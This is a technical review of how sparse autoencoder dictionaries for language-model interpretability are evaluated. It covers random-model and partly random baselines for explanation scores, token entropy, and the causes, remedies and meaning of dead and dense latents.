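Researchers build a null baseline by removing what the score is supposed to detect and keeping everything else the same, and then they score it. Suppose a dictionary averages 0.90 on a test where guessing gives 0.50, and the null baseline averages 0.88. The dictionary beats guessing by 0.40 and the baseline beats guessing by 0.38, so 95% of the dictionary's gain over guessing did not require what the researchers removed. Only the remaining 0.02 could be evidence for it. The original dictionary may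 still contain what they removed, but its score would have been nearly the same without it.

Researchers have randomised either the language model or part of the autoencoder.

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made a random network by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer model. This kept the weights' values but destroyed the arrangement that training had produced. They then trained a second dictionary on the shuffled model and compared it in three ways with the dictionary from the original model.

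A human annotator rated the trained model's latents as more interpretable than the shuffled model's. This comparison was biased towards the trained model, because the rating depended partly on whether a latent's effect on the output made sense, and in a shuffled model it could not. In an automated test of the same effect, a language model read each latent's description and judged which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model and 0.50, which is chance level, for the shuffled one.

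In the remaining comparison, the one closest to the explanation scores that developers now publish, Claude predicted each latent's activations from its description. The shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Heap and colleagues cite this study as one where explanation scores separated trained from random models, which is true of the output test but not of this activation test.

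The shuffled model had a higher median score because more of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". These latents were easy to describe because they fired on the same token even at their weakest activations. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as individual neurons.

### Trained and random Pythia models

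Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on five versions each of five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any other processing.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
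| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Learned |
| Noise control | Learned | New random noise every time a token occurs |

They trained TopK dictionaries on every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary. They reported fuzzing and detection results as an AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

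In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low, but their gap with the trained model narrowed as the models grew. Training the dictionaries on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two models tested.

Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, whose activations are easier to predict. For Pythia-1B, they also trained dictionaries with only two latents per activation value and four active latents per token. These did clearly worse on explained variance, but their explanation scores were similar, which counts against that suggestion.

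Comparing samples of 100 latents could miss a modest difference in average score. The paper lists individual scores for 16 latents of the trained Pythia-6.9B, two from each layer studied, and these have a standard deviation of 0.11. With 100 latents in each sample, chance alone could shift the difference between two averages by about 0.03. A real difference of that size could go unnoticed in any one layer, but a much larger one would probably have shown up across so many layers.

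### Why a random network can score well

The noise control helps explain the random models' scores. It keeps everything the model learned about processing text but no longer gives each token a fixed vector, and its scores fall to chance. The fully random versions have only those fixed vectors, and they score well. A consistent vector for each token is evidently enough for a high average score.

Heap and colleagues show mathematically how a random layer can preserve structure in its input. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, stored in a matrix $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero, plus some noise $e$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

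$$Wx = W(Dz + e) = (WD)\,z + We$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so the same few features are present. A dictionary trained on $Wx$ could find them just as one trained on $x$ could.

Real layers are not purely linear, and random networks may also create sparse structure. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues passed sums of sparse features and, separately, Gaussian noise through random two-layer networks. Autoencoders could reconstruct both sets of outputs almost equally sparsely, although the inputs had differed much more in this respect. They do not settle whether structure preserved from the input or structure created by the network matters more in full language models. For explanation scores, the noise control suggests that preserved structure matters more, because a trained network fed with noise did not produce latents that a language model could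 describe. This evidence is indirect because the control did not use random weights.

Language data may be especially likely to produce high scores that reflect structure in the text rather than in the model. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which dictionaries found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Individual words are often rare and carry meaning, so a method that looks for rare patterns in text will find meaningful ones. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

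### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models' latents to be more abstract even where the average scores were the same. To check this, they measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. They took the passages that activate a latent most and added up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the *token entropy* is

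$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of zero. If half of a latent's activation falls on "growth", a quarter on "progress" and a quarter on "development", its entropy is 1.5 bits. The published values for individual latents all lie between 0 and 1, so Heap and colleagues probably rescaled them.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. These four latents from Pythia-6.9B show why both numbers are necessary:

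| Latent | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 4: the word "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained, layer 20: parts of personal names | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Trained, layer 24: word endings | 0.738 | 0.698 |
| Noise control, layer 0: no clear pattern | 0.556 | 0.503 |

A random network could produce a latent like the one for "black". The latent for personal names is better evidence of learning, because it fires on many different tokens and a description still predicts when it fires. Heap and colleagues plotted each latent's entropy against its score, and only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high scores. In the random models, latents that fired on more tokens generally scored worse.

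The 16 listed latents also suggest that abstract latents can lower a dictionary's average score. The four from layers 0 and 4 have an average entropy of 0.10 and an average score of 0.94, while the four from layers 24 and 28 have an average entropy of 0.52 and an average score of 0.71. This is a very small sample, but one dictionary may score higher than another simply because it has more latents for single words.

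Token entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that it measures abstraction directly. It does not account for context when a latent responds to one token only in certain contexts. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. These latents would have entropy close to zero, although recognising mathematical writing takes more than recognising "the".

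### SAEBench's more favourable result

Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller comparison and found larger differences. They trained TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-1B, in both its final version and its randomly initialized version (step 0). The final model's dictionaries did much better at probing with a few latents and at removing spurious correlations. They also did better at preserving the model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced its activations, measured relative to replacing the activations with zeros. The random model's dictionaries scored higher only on the measure that switches off latents for one category of text, where comparisons between models are unreliable. The final model's explanation scores were only "slightly higher".

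Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their explanation scores may differ from those of Heap and colleagues partly because they used detection, whereas the earlier study's main results used fuzzing. The scoring method is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Heap and colleagues also ran detection and found similar scores for trained and random models. The studies also differ in dictionary size, scoring model, number of latents scored and layers covered. But the two sets of explanation scores hardly conflict, since a sample of 100 latents could miss a slight advantage for the trained model in one layer.

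Tests with labelled concepts, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, show larger differences, but these partly reflect the models rather than the dictionaries. A probe on all the activation values was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so the random model's activations contained less of the information that the latents were supposed to isolate. Comparing latents with individual activation values within the random model avoids this problem. The latents did about as well or worse, so the dictionary added nothing for these concepts, even though its explanation scores were far higher than those of individual activation values.

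### Three partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They trained three restricted dictionaries alongside each normal one:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder trains freely.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains freely.
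- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one test, causal editing, the researchers try to change one fact in the model without disturbing others. For example, they transfer latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then check whether the model now outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French as its language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the second. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12, with an L0 of 160.

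| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline figures for explanation and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on all three. The soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 behind on probing with one latent and 0.13 behind with five, and the frozen decoder was 0.17 behind on causal editing.

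The gaps look even larger when the scores are compared with a baseline for each test. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first fact and succeed completely on the second. The fully trained dictionary beats that by 0.22 and the frozen decoder by only 0.05. For probing, Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B when they used the model's individual activation values instead of latents. The soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder are therefore no better than using no dictionary on this test. But the fully trained dictionary beats 0.65 by only about 0.07, and the frozen decoder achieves more than half of that gain.

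The editing results from other layers are limited as evidence for the same reason. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.491 to 0.509. Editing hardly worked with any of them, so the similar scores are not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

### What the restricted dictionaries still learn

An explanation score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder in the soft-frozen dictionary could learn freely, so the dictionary's high explanation score shows that latents can become easy to describe while their directions stay near random values. It does not show that latents with random firing patterns are easy to describe.

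The frozen encoder is a direct test of firing patterns, and it scored clearly worse than the fully trained dictionary. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Explanation scores can evidently distinguish a random encoder from a trained one, although some of the random encoder's latents are still easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. This matters most for probing, where researchers search the whole dictionary for the best latent.

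The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If $w_0$ is a latent's starting direction, the rule allows it to move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any direction at right angles to $w_0$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to match a given feature's direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can match a feature partially. One that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. That leaves room for a good deal of learning.

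They answer this objection with stricter limits. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowers the coefficient of $u$ from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance dropped from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The editing result is good evidence for their view, because the score stayed far above 0.5 with much less room to learn. The probing result is weaker evidence, because accuracy was already about the same as for individual activation values and had little room to fall.

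They also tracked a normal dictionary during training. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. They hypothesize that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well by learning which of its nearly random directions to combine.

### Small gaps that may be real

Korznikov and colleagues found that trained dictionaries usually did better than restricted ones, even on the two task-based measures. They ran 30 comparisons on each of three measures, with three training runs per dictionary. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for causal editing. A "match" in the remaining comparisons could mean that the scores were equal or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart.

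The differences that were not significant could still be substantial. In the headline probing comparison, the trained dictionary scored 0.721 against 0.692, and the published spreads give a 95% interval for its advantage of roughly −0.03 to 0.08. The true advantage could be zero, or it could exceed the 0.07 by which the trained dictionary beats individual activation values.

The explanation scores are less certain because they come from one run with 200 latents per dictionary. Chanin's minimum reliable difference of 0.016 was for samples of 1,000 latents. With 200, it would be about 0.036 if the two tests are equally noisy. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is therefore too small to tell whether training helped.

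### What the results rule out

The results from the random models support the warning that a high average explanation score does not show that a dictionary has found features the model learned. An average of about 0.9 also does not show that the model uses a latent's direction, because latents in the restricted dictionaries, whose directions stayed near random values, scored almost as high.

None of this shows that trained dictionaries contain only trivial latents, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. Three findings point to something that random networks lack: the latents with both high token entropy and high explanation scores, the output test on the one-layer model, and SAEBench's probing results.

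A developer could make an average score more informative by publishing the baseline's score next to it. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines, along with measures meant to capture how abstract the latents are. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted dictionaries on the same data as the new one, with several seeds where possible, and comparing them with the new dictionary separately on each measure. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so adding the three baselines would roughly quadruple the training time.

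## Do dead and dense latents mark a bad dictionary?

Measuring the shares of dead and dense latents only requires running the model and dictionary on some text and counting how often each latent fires, whereas an explanation score needs a language model as judge. On a histogram of firing frequencies, latents below a low cutoff count as dead and those above a high cutoff count as dense. Developers long treated both as failures of training, and later work supports this view for most dead latents but not for many dense ones.

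### The histogram of firing frequencies

Bricken and colleagues define a latent's density as the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero. They plot densities on a logarithmic scale because some latents fire thousands of times as often as others. One of their histograms has two peaks, at densities of about one token in 10 million and one in 100,000. Almost all the latents around the higher-density peak seemed interpretable to them, but almost none around the lower-density peak did. They consider this "ultralow density cluster" an artefact of training. With many latents and a heavy sparsity penalty, the peaks often overlap, so density alone no longer separates the two groups.

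Gao and colleagues looked for the two peaks in their own dictionaries and did not find them. On a logarithmic scale, their latents' densities form roughly a single bell curve, with no gap where a cutoff would naturally go.

The average of the histogram follows from two numbers that developers already publish. If a dictionary has $M$ latents and $L_0$ of them are active on a typical token, then

$$\text{average firing frequency} = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

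The three latents of the toy dictionary in the first section fire on two, two and one of the four tokens, so their average frequency is 5/12, which is the L0 of 1.25 divided by the number of latents. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues have fewer than 300 latents active per token, so the average latent fires less than once per 3,500 tokens in the dictionary with a million latents and less than once per 110,000 tokens in the one with 34 million. Enlarging a dictionary at the same L0 makes its latents fire less often on average, so more of them may fall below a fixed cutoff even if training went equally well.

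### When a latent counts as dead

Researchers use very different cutoffs for calling a latent dead. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues do so if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues set the limit at one token in a million. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests that latents active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens may count as dead, but adds that the threshold should vary with the situation.

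The 0.01% limit is one token in 10,000, so it would treat many interpretable latents as dead, since Bricken and colleagues found many that fire on around one token in 100,000. In Neel Nanda's replication, which Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, so the 0.01% limit would classify over half of that dictionary as dead.

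Chance also matters near the cutoff. Suppose a latent fires on average once per 10 million tokens, independently on each token. The probability that it stays silent throughout a sample of 10 million is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

The latent has a 37% chance of looking dead, although nothing is wrong with it. The table gives the chance of looking dead for other rates and sample sizes.

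| Average firing rate | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Once per 10 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Once per 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real latents are even more likely to look dead, because they tend to fire in bursts. A latent for a rare script might fire a hundred times in one document and then not at all in the next billion tokens. Any report of a dead fraction should therefore include the number of tokens it was measured on, and preferably the source of the text.

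A count of silent latents can also miss some that are effectively dead. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more of the ultralow density cluster, and concluded that some latents are dead in practice before they go silent. *SynthSAEBench* reports something similar on artificial data, where latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, but far less often than the test required. It attributes this to the autoencoders settling into poor solutions.

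### Why latents die

Training updates a latent only on tokens where it fires, because when its activation is zero, a small change to its encoder weights doesn't change the reconstruction. A latent that stops firing on all text will therefore normally stay dead.

The sparsity penalty can push a latent into this state. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary notes, traced the ultralow density cluster to latents that had never learned a useful direction. Whenever such a latent fires, it adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training reduces its activation a little further. The latents' encoder weights had become very similar, while their decoder directions looked random.

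Bricken and colleagues report that more latents also die with a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive training data or very long training. Allowing fewer active latents per input can have the same effect. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dictionaries of 9,216 latents on embeddings from a Gemini model, each a single vector representing a whole passage for medical search. The share of dead latents was 4% with 256 active per passage, 14% with 128 and 29% with 64.

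Some latents cannot fire even before training starts. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained dictionaries with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced the dead latents to activations in which a few numbers are large and nearly constant. Suppose one number is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that number is +0.01 gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

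In general, a latent with encoder weights $w$ receives a fixed part and a varying part from an activation $x$ with average $\mu$:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by $\gamma$, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly initialised weights, they derive the share of latents whose value never rises above zero:

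$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 samples. The share is about 0.001% at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. It can be much higher in TopK dictionaries, because the latents that best match the average activation are selected on every input. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, up to 99.2% can be dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that never rose above zero and 0.89 with the share that TopK never selected.

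The same mechanism produces latents that never fire and latents that always fire. A dictionary with many of both may therefore have a single, fixable problem in how the developer prepared the activations.

### Reviving dead latents

Bricken and colleagues revived latents by *resampling* them at four points during training:

1. They listed the latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and picked one input for each dead latent, favouring those with the highest loss.
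3. They pointed the latent's direction at its chosen input.
4. They gave it small encoder weights, a fifth of the average length for live latents, so that it would at first fire only weakly and on similar inputs.

Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the more frequent, mostly interpretable group. It also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail.

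Gao and colleagues used an *auxiliary loss* instead. Once a latent has been silent for about 10 million tokens, it joins a pool of dead latents. On each token, the 512 or so dead latents with the highest values try to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the live latents left behind. If their attempt is $\hat{e}$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Dead latents now have something to learn from, and the extra computation is only about 10%. Gao and colleagues also started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Without either measure, up to 90% of latents died in their GPT-2 experiments, and reconstruction was substantially worse.

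A revived latent does not necessarily capture a new feature. In the toy dictionary, the error on tokens A, B and C is always (1, 1), because the encoder biases subtract too much. Suppose the dictionary also had a fourth, dead latent with direction (0.6, 0.8). With an activation of 1.4, it would add (0.84, 1.12) and cut the squared error on each of these tokens from 2 to 0.04. The auxiliary loss would encourage this, and the dead fraction would fall from 25% to zero. But the revived latent would fire on all three tokens and represent only the constant error caused by the encoder biases.

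Remedies for dead latents also work better in some settings than in others. On the Gemini embeddings, *Explanations that Transfer* reports that an auxiliary loss cut the dead fraction from 29.4% to 0.4% with 64 active latents, and from 14% to 2% with 128. But Anthropic found that a related method, ghost gradients, helped a lot on one-layer models and little on larger ones. Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss helps latents that TopK does not select, but not those that a large average activation holds below zero. The latter can recover only once the autoencoder's bias has learned the average, and in simulations with a high $\gamma$, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

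Subtracting the average activation before training removes the obstacle. For ESM3, a protein model, this reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero, and the resulting dictionary recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. This is the best evidence that a high dead fraction can be a sign of a real defect, because fixing the cause of the dead latents also improved the dictionary on a separate test.

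### Published dead fractions

The 2024 figures for dead latents in the largest dictionaries are now mainly of historical interest. Templeton and colleagues reported that about 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary with one million, 35% in one with four million, and 65% in one with 34 million. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, or nearly 12 million. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the waste. Gao and colleagues soon reported that 7% were dead in their GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents, also counting a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. Latents that activate only rarely are therefore unlikely to explain the 65% on their own.

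| Dictionary | Latents | Test for a dead latent | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | Silent for 10 million tokens | 65% |
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | 16 million | Silent for 10 million tokens | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues | 73,728 | Fires on less than one token in a million | 0.1% |
| Gemini embeddings, *Explanations that Transfer* | 9,216 | Silent on the training passages and queries | 0.4% to 29% |
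| AlphaFold3, Simon and colleagues | Same as for GPT-2 | Silent on all inputs tested | 72% |

The last three rows date from 2026 and come from research papers rather than large public releases. For the Gemma Scope 2 release, McDougall and colleagues plotted firing frequencies over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens but did not report a dead fraction in their evaluation. Google published the weights, so anyone can compute one.

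Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead latents for every language model they tried. If a language model's dictionary has a large fraction of dead latents, the cause is therefore more likely to be the training method or the dictionary's size than an unavoidable property of the model. This inference is weaker for dictionaries with millions of latents, where each latent has much less text to learn from.

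### Deleting latents instead of reviving them

Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 30,000 never fire on a test sample. If the developer deletes these and publishes the remaining 70,000, the dead fraction on that sample falls from 30% to zero. The deleted latents had zero activation on every token in the sample, so the reconstructions, explained variance, L0 and loss recovered on it stay the same.

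The developer could also add 30,000 latents with biases so negative that they can never fire. This would bring the dead fraction back to 30%, again without affecting reconstruction. A dead fraction of zero can therefore result from careful training, from deleting dead latents, or from a dictionary too small to have room for rare features.

The number of live latents is harder to misread. It stays at 70,000 after both the deletion and the padding. Among the Claude dictionaries, the one with by far the highest dead fraction also had by far the most live latents.

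Some of the 30,000 latents may respond to text that the test sample did not include, such as a rare language or an unusual file format. Deleting them would make the dictionary worse on that text, and testing on the sample would not detect the loss.

Latents can fire without having learned anything worth describing, so a low dead fraction doesn't show that a dictionary is good. In the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, only 0.5% of latents were dead when every direction stayed at its random starting value, and 1% were dead when the encoder weights stayed at theirs.

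### Dense latents as training failures

There is no standard cutoff for dense latents, but many researchers call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Such a latent seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary, and the passages that activate it usually have no obvious theme.

Early experience with dense latents was mostly bad. In the same notes from 2024, Anthropic described a new sparsity penalty that improved both of the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret, and the researchers traced this to an increase in latents that fired frequently, some more than 10% of the time. They could not fix the problem and set the penalty aside.

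Gao and colleagues warned more generally that an autoencoder allowed many active latents could learn the few hundred directions that explain the most variance and use them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. To detect this, they averaged the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents in each GPT-2 dictionary, one for each dimension of the activations. Many dense latents appeared when about 256 latents were active per token, and especially at 512. At that point, adding latents hardly improved reconstruction, removing a single latent no longer had a narrow effect on the output, and the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable.

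The smallest dictionary at this setting had 2,048 latents, so the average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens (512/2,048). Explanations built from simple token patterns still fitted these latents well, because a latent that fires on nearly everything is easy to predict. A test of how well explanations predict only whether a latent fires may therefore favor dense dictionaries.

Gao and colleagues could interpret some of the dense latents. The two densest in their GPT-2 dictionaries were the same however they trained the dictionary. One fired on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of a passage, and the other fired on about 35%, more towards the beginning. Another fired on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess moves. Several dense latents had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues took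 this to be a symptom of "optimization failure", because the partner might exist only to cancel the first latent's mistaken activations.

### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. If the training procedure caused dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but very few did. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

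Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents levels off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training does not remove them.

The experiment is good evidence that something in the activations gives rise to dense latents, but it does not show that the model uses it. The comparison matched the number of directions removed but perhaps not their importance, because dense latents probably account for much more of the variance than the same number of ordinary ones. An autoencoder might need dense latents to rebuild any large component that is always present in the activations, even if that component carries no information. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents aligned with the decoder bias, the constant added to every reconstruction. The always-on latents that Simon and colleagues trace to a large average activation might be similar, though neither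 study tests the connection.

Training also determines whether dense latents appear at all. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalized latents that fired often, and with an aggressive version of the penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. The underlying Gemma 3 models may well contain the same ever-present signals as Gemma 2. If so, the dictionary must spread them over several latents that fire less often or leave them in the reconstruction error.

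### Opposing pairs

Sun and colleagues noticed the same opposing partners as Gao and colleagues and measured how common they are. For each latent $i$, they looked for the latent $j$ that maximises

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\left(w^{enc}_i, w^{enc}_j\right) \times \cos\left(w^{dec}_i, w^{dec}_j\right)$$

where the cosines compare encoder weights and decoder directions. Two latents with cosines of −0.97 and −0.98 would have a score of 0.95. Two near-copies could score just as high, but Sun and colleagues checked and found that scores close to 1 came only from opposites. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, and for two autoencoder designs.

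Dense latents may come in pairs because a latent's activation cannot be negative, which is a simpler explanation than a failure of optimization. A single latent can represent only one side of a quantity that varies above and below its midpoint. To represent position in a passage, for example, one latent can become more active towards the end and its partner towards the beginning. Together, the two latents cover one line in activation space. If this explanation is right, a count of dense latents counts many underlying signals twice.

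### Types of dense latent

To find out what dense latents do, Sun and colleagues devised an automatic test for each of six types and ran the tests on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Type | What the latents track | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, passage throughout |
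| Context-binding | A topic that changes from one passage to the next | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Typically one opposing pair |

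The evidence is strongest for some of the nullspace latents. The last step of a language model multiplies the activations by a matrix to score every possible next token, and some directions have almost no direct effect on these scores. They can still affect the scores indirectly, because the model first divides each activation by its overall size. A large component in one of these directions therefore shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of nullspace latents, the model's predictions became more confident. Most of this effect disappeared when they held the divisor constant, as this account predicts. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect.

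Alphabet latents are easy to recognise from their outputs. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents of this type at layer 25. If these are 20% of the layer's dense latents, it has about 105 of them, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they account for at least 10 of the latents active on an average token, which can be a substantial part of L0.

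Context-binding latents are the most relevant type for anyone who relies on explanation scores. One latent in layer 12 fired on facts about casinos in one passage and on healthcare in another, while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer in the first and on a press conference in the second. When a language model saw five examples from the same passage, it described the latent in specific terms, such as references to a particular book series. When the examples came from different passages, it gave vague descriptions such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

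Sun and colleagues suspect that such a pair marks whichever topic is current, rather than a fixed one. To test this, they pushed the model along each direction while it continued a passage, and a second language model judged which latent's earlier examples the continuation resembled. For 11 of the most successful pairs, the judge was undecided on 2 to 5% of continuations when the examples came from the same passage, and on 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. Such a latent would score low on ordinary explanation tests because no single description fits it, even though its effect is consistent. Sun and colleagues caution that it might still represent something general that nobody has managed to describe.

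### Dense latents without an explanation

Across all layers, the six types cover less than half of the dense latents. Layer 25 is better understood than most, since nullspace and alphabet latents alone make up as much as 60% of its dense latents. Some of the classified latents also lack an interpretation. We don't know what the principal-component pairs mean, although we know their direction, and Sun and colleagues suggest that nullspace latents with no effect on confidence might track some other internal signal.

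They expect that some of the remaining dense latents are noisy mixtures of several sparse features, so the older view would be right about those. Others may be blends of real signals. Two latents that fire on most tokens can reconstruct two dense signals as well when each latent combines both as when each represents one, and a sparsity penalty does little to separate signals that are nearly always present together. They also chose the thresholds for the six types by judgment, partly to illustrate the results, and analyzed only one model in detail, with one dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer.

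The share of dense latents also depends on the layer and the cutoff. In layers 0 to 4 of Gemma 2 2B, it jumps at cutoffs of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 30%. It is stable in the middle layers and rises in the last two. Two developers who each report the share for a single layer could give quite different figures for the same model if they choose different layers or cutoffs.

### What each fraction can diagnose

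A high dead fraction on a large, stated sample is good evidence of wasted capacity. It is most informative when a developer compares layers or training runs with the same settings. In ESM3, for example, the dead fraction ranged from under 20% to over 80% between layers, which led Simon and colleagues to identify the activations as the cause. A low dead fraction rules out only this kind of waste. Outsiders would learn more from the number of live latents, the number of tokens tested and whether the developer deleted any latents before counting.

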